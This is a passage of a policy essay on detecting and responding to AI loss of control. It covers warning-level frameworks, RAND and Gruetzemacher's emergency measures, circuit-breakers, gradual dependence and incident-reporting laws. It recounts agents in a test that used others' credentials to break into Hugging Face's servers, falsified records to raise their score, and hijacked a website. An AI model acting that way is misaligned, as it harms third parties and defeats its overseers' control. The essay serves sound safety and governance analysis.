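Recovery time may be the most useful of these measurements. Researchers have found that many systems recover more slowly from small shocks as they approach a tipping point. The earlier equation for human control, dx/dt = −*r* + *x* − *x*³, behaves this way. A small disturbance fades at the rate 3*x*² − 1, which is 2 when the pressure *r* is 0 and *x* is 1. At a pressure of 0.38, just short of collapse, *x* is 0.63 and the rate is 0.19. Control has fallen by only about a third, but recovery takes more than ten times as long.

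Nobody knows whether real institutions follow this equation. Still, it would be easy to record how long each hospital or tax office takes to return to normal after its AI system fails for a day, and to check whether that time is growing.

### Indications and warning

During the Cold War, American intelligence agencies used a method called indications and warning to judge from scattered evidence whether an attack was coming. The method starts with a list of things to watch for. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, applies it to AI. The paper distinguishes an indicator, a behaviour that would signal movement towards a loss of control, from an indication, documented evidence that the behaviour has occurred.

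They propose seven indicators:

- scheming
- manipulation
- deception
- self-preservation
- unauthorised acquisition of resources
- goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation
- drift, in which a system's good behaviour gradually degrades

They also propose a scale of warning levels. At Level 0, nobody has observed any of these behaviours, and at Level 1, they have appeared only in research or controlled tests. Isolated incidents in real use raise the level to 2, and a consistent pattern across several uses raises it to 3. The signs of Level 4 include widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At Level 5, control mechanisms have fundamentally failed.

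The Hugging Face incident shows how one indicator, unauthorised acquisition of resources, could lead to a decision. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues suggest watching for unexpected network connections and unusual requests for permission, so a security team would know before a test began what should worry it. In the incident, agents used other people's login details to enter a company's servers, which was an indication that unauthorised acquisition was happening. The team would then assign a warning level, which would determine what happened next.

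The level is hard to assign. The agents were taking part in a controlled test, which suggests Level 1, but they broke into a real company, which suggests Level 2. Similar break-ins by other developers' models suggest Level 3. Agents also falsified records and did measurable harm, so someone could argue for Level 4. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues connect many of the conditions with "and/or", so it is unclear how many a case must meet.

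They also do not say what to do at each level, although the method is supposed to let people prepare scripted responses. OpenAI could have decided in advance to stop a test within an hour of any unauthorised connection, and to let only someone outside the testing team restart it. The staff on duty when the security tool raised its alarm on 27 June would then not have had to decide whether to continue.

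The best answer to Yudkowsky's essay came from a commenter, who pointed out that people respond to fire alarms partly because schools have drilled them since childhood. The trigger can be somewhat arbitrary, and the evidence behind it debatable, if people have agreed on and practised the response beforehand.

A scripted response must cause little enough disruption to be tolerable when the alarm is false. Imagine 1,000 tests, of which ten involve a real escape. A tool that catches 90% of escapes and wrongly flags 5% of harmless tests would raise about 59 alarms, only nine of them real. The resulting 15% chance that an alarm is real easily justifies stopping a test for a day, but would rarely justify cutting off a region's internet.

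The list of indicators has a large gap for gradual loss of control. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expect loss of control to emerge gradually, as AI gains influence over social and economic decisions, but all seven indicators describe the behaviour of AI systems. A country could be at Level 0, with every AI system working as intended, and still be unable to feed itself without AI. The measurements in the table above would fill part of this gap.

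### RAND's recommendations

A year before the break-in, the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) warned that there were no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Detection depended mostly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking. Containment might fail if an AI system gained control of significant resources before anyone noticed.

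Somani and colleagues organise their recommendations by the stages of an emergency. To detect one, governments and developers should agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for recognising it, improve their tests, and share information, including about who has large amounts of computing power. To escalate a warning, developers should write clear protocols and rehearse them, while governments should consider mandatory reporting and protect whistleblowers. To contain an incident, developers should prepare fast, flexible measures, and governments should help protect models from theft. Somani and colleagues also want more research on containment and alignment, and better coordination between countries.

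The events of summer 2026 most strongly support the advice on escalation. OpenAI detected trouble several weeks before the attack, so better detection alone might not have prevented it. The company needed a rule requiring a halt when an alarm was raised. The recommendations are less useful against gradual loss of control, because Somani and colleagues define loss of control as a failure to constrain an autonomous AI system. A rehearsed protocol would help little if gradual loss never produced an event that triggered it.

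### Gruetzemacher's taxonomy

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly from cases in which it would be impossible. Emergency response plans make sense only for the first kind. People have to prevent the second kind, or make recovery possible by preparing defences that even a very capable AI could not get around. For example, power stations could keep physical shutdown controls that no cyberattack can bypass.

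Gruetzemacher divides the costly cases by cause. In an adversarial case, an AI system intentionally undermines human control. Because the system adapts, people need increasingly severe measures, each authorised at a higher level, and they should keep each measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. In an accidental case, control fails for structural reasons, such as many systems interacting too fast for anyone to intervene. For these cases he recommends circuit-breakers that act automatically, separate the systems and reset quickly. Stock exchanges already halt trading this way when prices plunge, and nuclear reactors shut themselves down when readings leave the safe range.

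Three classes of severity determine how drastic the measures should be.

| Class | Adversarial case | Accidental case |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no significant limits on critical infrastructure | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems | Automatic kill switches, human checkpoints |
| 1: significant limits | Shutting down networks and data centres | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators, splitting of national networks |
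| 2: widespread shutdown | Cutting power and production, despite catastrophic damage | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries |

He thinks automatic triggers generally suit Class 2 badly, because a false alarm would be a catastrophe in itself.

Two months before the Hugging Face break-in, Gruetzemacher gave a very similar case as an example of Class 0. In it, an agent attacks outside systems through unknown software flaws, someone detects and stops it, and the developer either moves later tests to a more secure environment or abandons them. The real incident is harder to classify as adversarial or accidental. The agents attacked deliberately and falsified records, but they were trying to get a better score, and nobody had planned their cooperation.

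METR's investigators published their analysis of the agents' motives about six weeks after the attack, but responders would have had only hours to act. Gruetzemacher leaves detection out of his framework and acknowledges that this omits the problem of telling the two kinds apart. A sensible default would be to trip a circuit-breaker at once and keep it open, as in an adversarial case, until investigators understood what had happened. The extra downtime is worth it in a test but might not be in a hospital.

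### Circuit-breakers and slow capture

Gruetzemacher calls gradual disempowerment "slow capture" and puts it among the accidental cases. One argument for this is that no AI system is plotting, so there is no enemy to defeat. Another is that an automatic breaker would not need people to decide collectively to switch the systems off, and he describes losing the ability to make that decision as part of the danger.

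People would have to bear the consequences if a circuit breaker disconnected AI systems they depended on. A trading halt works because an economy can manage without a stock exchange for a few minutes, and because panic can fade in that time. But a hospital whose AI was disconnected briefly would be just as dependent on it when the system came back, and if the disconnection lasted a month, patients might die.

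Gruetzemacher also wants breakers to fail safe, meaning that a faulty one should disconnect the AI. But disconnecting the AI is dangerous for a grid company with no engineers left. Its managers would probably remove the breaker or raise its threshold until it could never trip.

A circuit-breaker cannot help a society that depends too heavily on its AI to switch it off. It could help earlier if it stopped further handovers to AI instead of existing services. For example, a regulator could require each hospital to work without AI for one day every three months, and forbid any hospital that failed from automating anything more until it passed. The drills would maintain skills and show how dependent the hospital had become. In Gruetzemacher's framework, such a rule fits better under resilience than emergency response. He uses "resilience" to mean preparations that make a loss of control less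 likely to be permanent or a shutdown less harmful.

### Why dependence makes every emergency measure more expensive

Gruetzemacher argues that people should use a class of measures only when the incident does roughly as much damage as the measures would. Dependence on AI makes the measures more damaging, so it raises that threshold and delays the response to a sudden loss of control too.

Suppose an AI system may be escaping, and a shutdown would prevent 100 units of harm if it is. Officials are 10% sure at first, and new evidence adds 5 percentage points every hour. If the shutdown itself would cause 20 units of harm, they should act once they are 20% sure, after two hours. If dependence on AI has raised that harm to 80 units, they should wait until they are 80% sure, which takes 14 hours. If it is above 100 units, they should never act, however sure they are. These numbers are invented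 and leave out the harm the system could do in the meantime, which is a reason to act sooner. Waiting 14 hours instead of two would also give a system that could spread 12 more hours to do so.

A shutdown does more harm the longer it lasts. Gruetzemacher warns that if people restore networks and power before removing the threat, they may face the same emergency again. Verifying that the threat is gone could take weeks, and a society that relies on AI to distribute food would be under heavy pressure to restart early.

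Backups make a shutdown less disruptive. If the grid company's engineers can balance the grid by hand, officials may be able to order a shutdown at the second hour instead of the fourteenth. These engineers also protect the company against gradual loss of control, so a government that does not know whether to expect gradual or sudden loss has good reason to fund them. Gruetzemacher adds that an AI system considering a takeover might be deterred if it expected people to be willing to use drastic measures.

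He says this benefit applies only to adversarial cases, because circuit-breakers trip without anyone's authorisation. That seems wrong, since somebody has to choose the threshold at which they trip, and a regulator that expects a shutdown to be ruinous will set it higher.

Gruetzemacher calls resilience politically tractable, unlike a pause. Keeping spare engineers is probably easier to defend politically than banning new models, but he also reports that no state has acted on research into how to feed people after a global catastrophe.

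### Duties to report incidents

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days. In August, an official from that office told legislators that the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local.

Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain why in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The law covers four kinds of incident, and three require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth requires a model to use deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to elicit it, and must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena thought the first two conditions were arguably met and the last was the hardest to satisfy. Laws in New York and Illinois use the same definition.

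The emergency office told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is reasonable, because too many trivial reports could hide the important ones. But Arnold and Llerena make the stronger argument that a developer often can't know whether an incident shows greater risk until someone has investigated, and reports are supposed to start the investigation. They would require reports of unexpected behaviour and security failures, including those involving unreleased models. A developer could send a short notice during an emergency and the details later.

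California accepts confidential reports from the public as well as from developers, through a portal described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. A victim such as Hugging Face could report an attack even if the developer had no duty to.

The EU's deadlines are shorter. Under the Code of Practice, companies report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a serious cybersecurity breach within five, according to *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP. Even reports this fast may come too late to stop a sudden loss of control. OpenAI's agents took about three days to go from the first request for help to the height of the attack. Deadlines of several days are adequate for learning from an incident, but stopping one requires alarms inside the company and the authority there to act on them.

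Neither set of rules does much about gradual loss of control. A hospital that finds it can no longer work without AI has not had an incident, and its supplier may have done nothing wrong. A separate duty to publish the results of backup drills would address this danger better than a longer list of reportable incidents.

### What is missing across borders

In September, Mission Local cited a Reuters report that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website in May. Nobody had disclosed OpenAI's link to the hijacking for months, and California's law did not cover the incident. Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act lets European authorities share confidential information with other countries that sign agreements to protect it. Arnold and Llerena urge the United States to use this provision, but note that some American states restrict sharing what they learn about companies' internal use of AI.

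Sharing reports would not settle who may act. Gruetzemacher concedes that no country could manage a major incident without either cooperating with other countries or violating their sovereignty. His international circuit-breakers would require several governments to agree in advance on when to shut systems down together, but he does not work out how they would reach such an agreement.

Governments would have to agree on whose evidence is sufficient, who can order a shutdown at any hour, and who pays if the alarm is false. If a runaway AI system were operating in three countries, the first to notice would have to persuade the other two to accept the damage of a shutdown. The country most dependent on AI would have the strongest reason to refuse.
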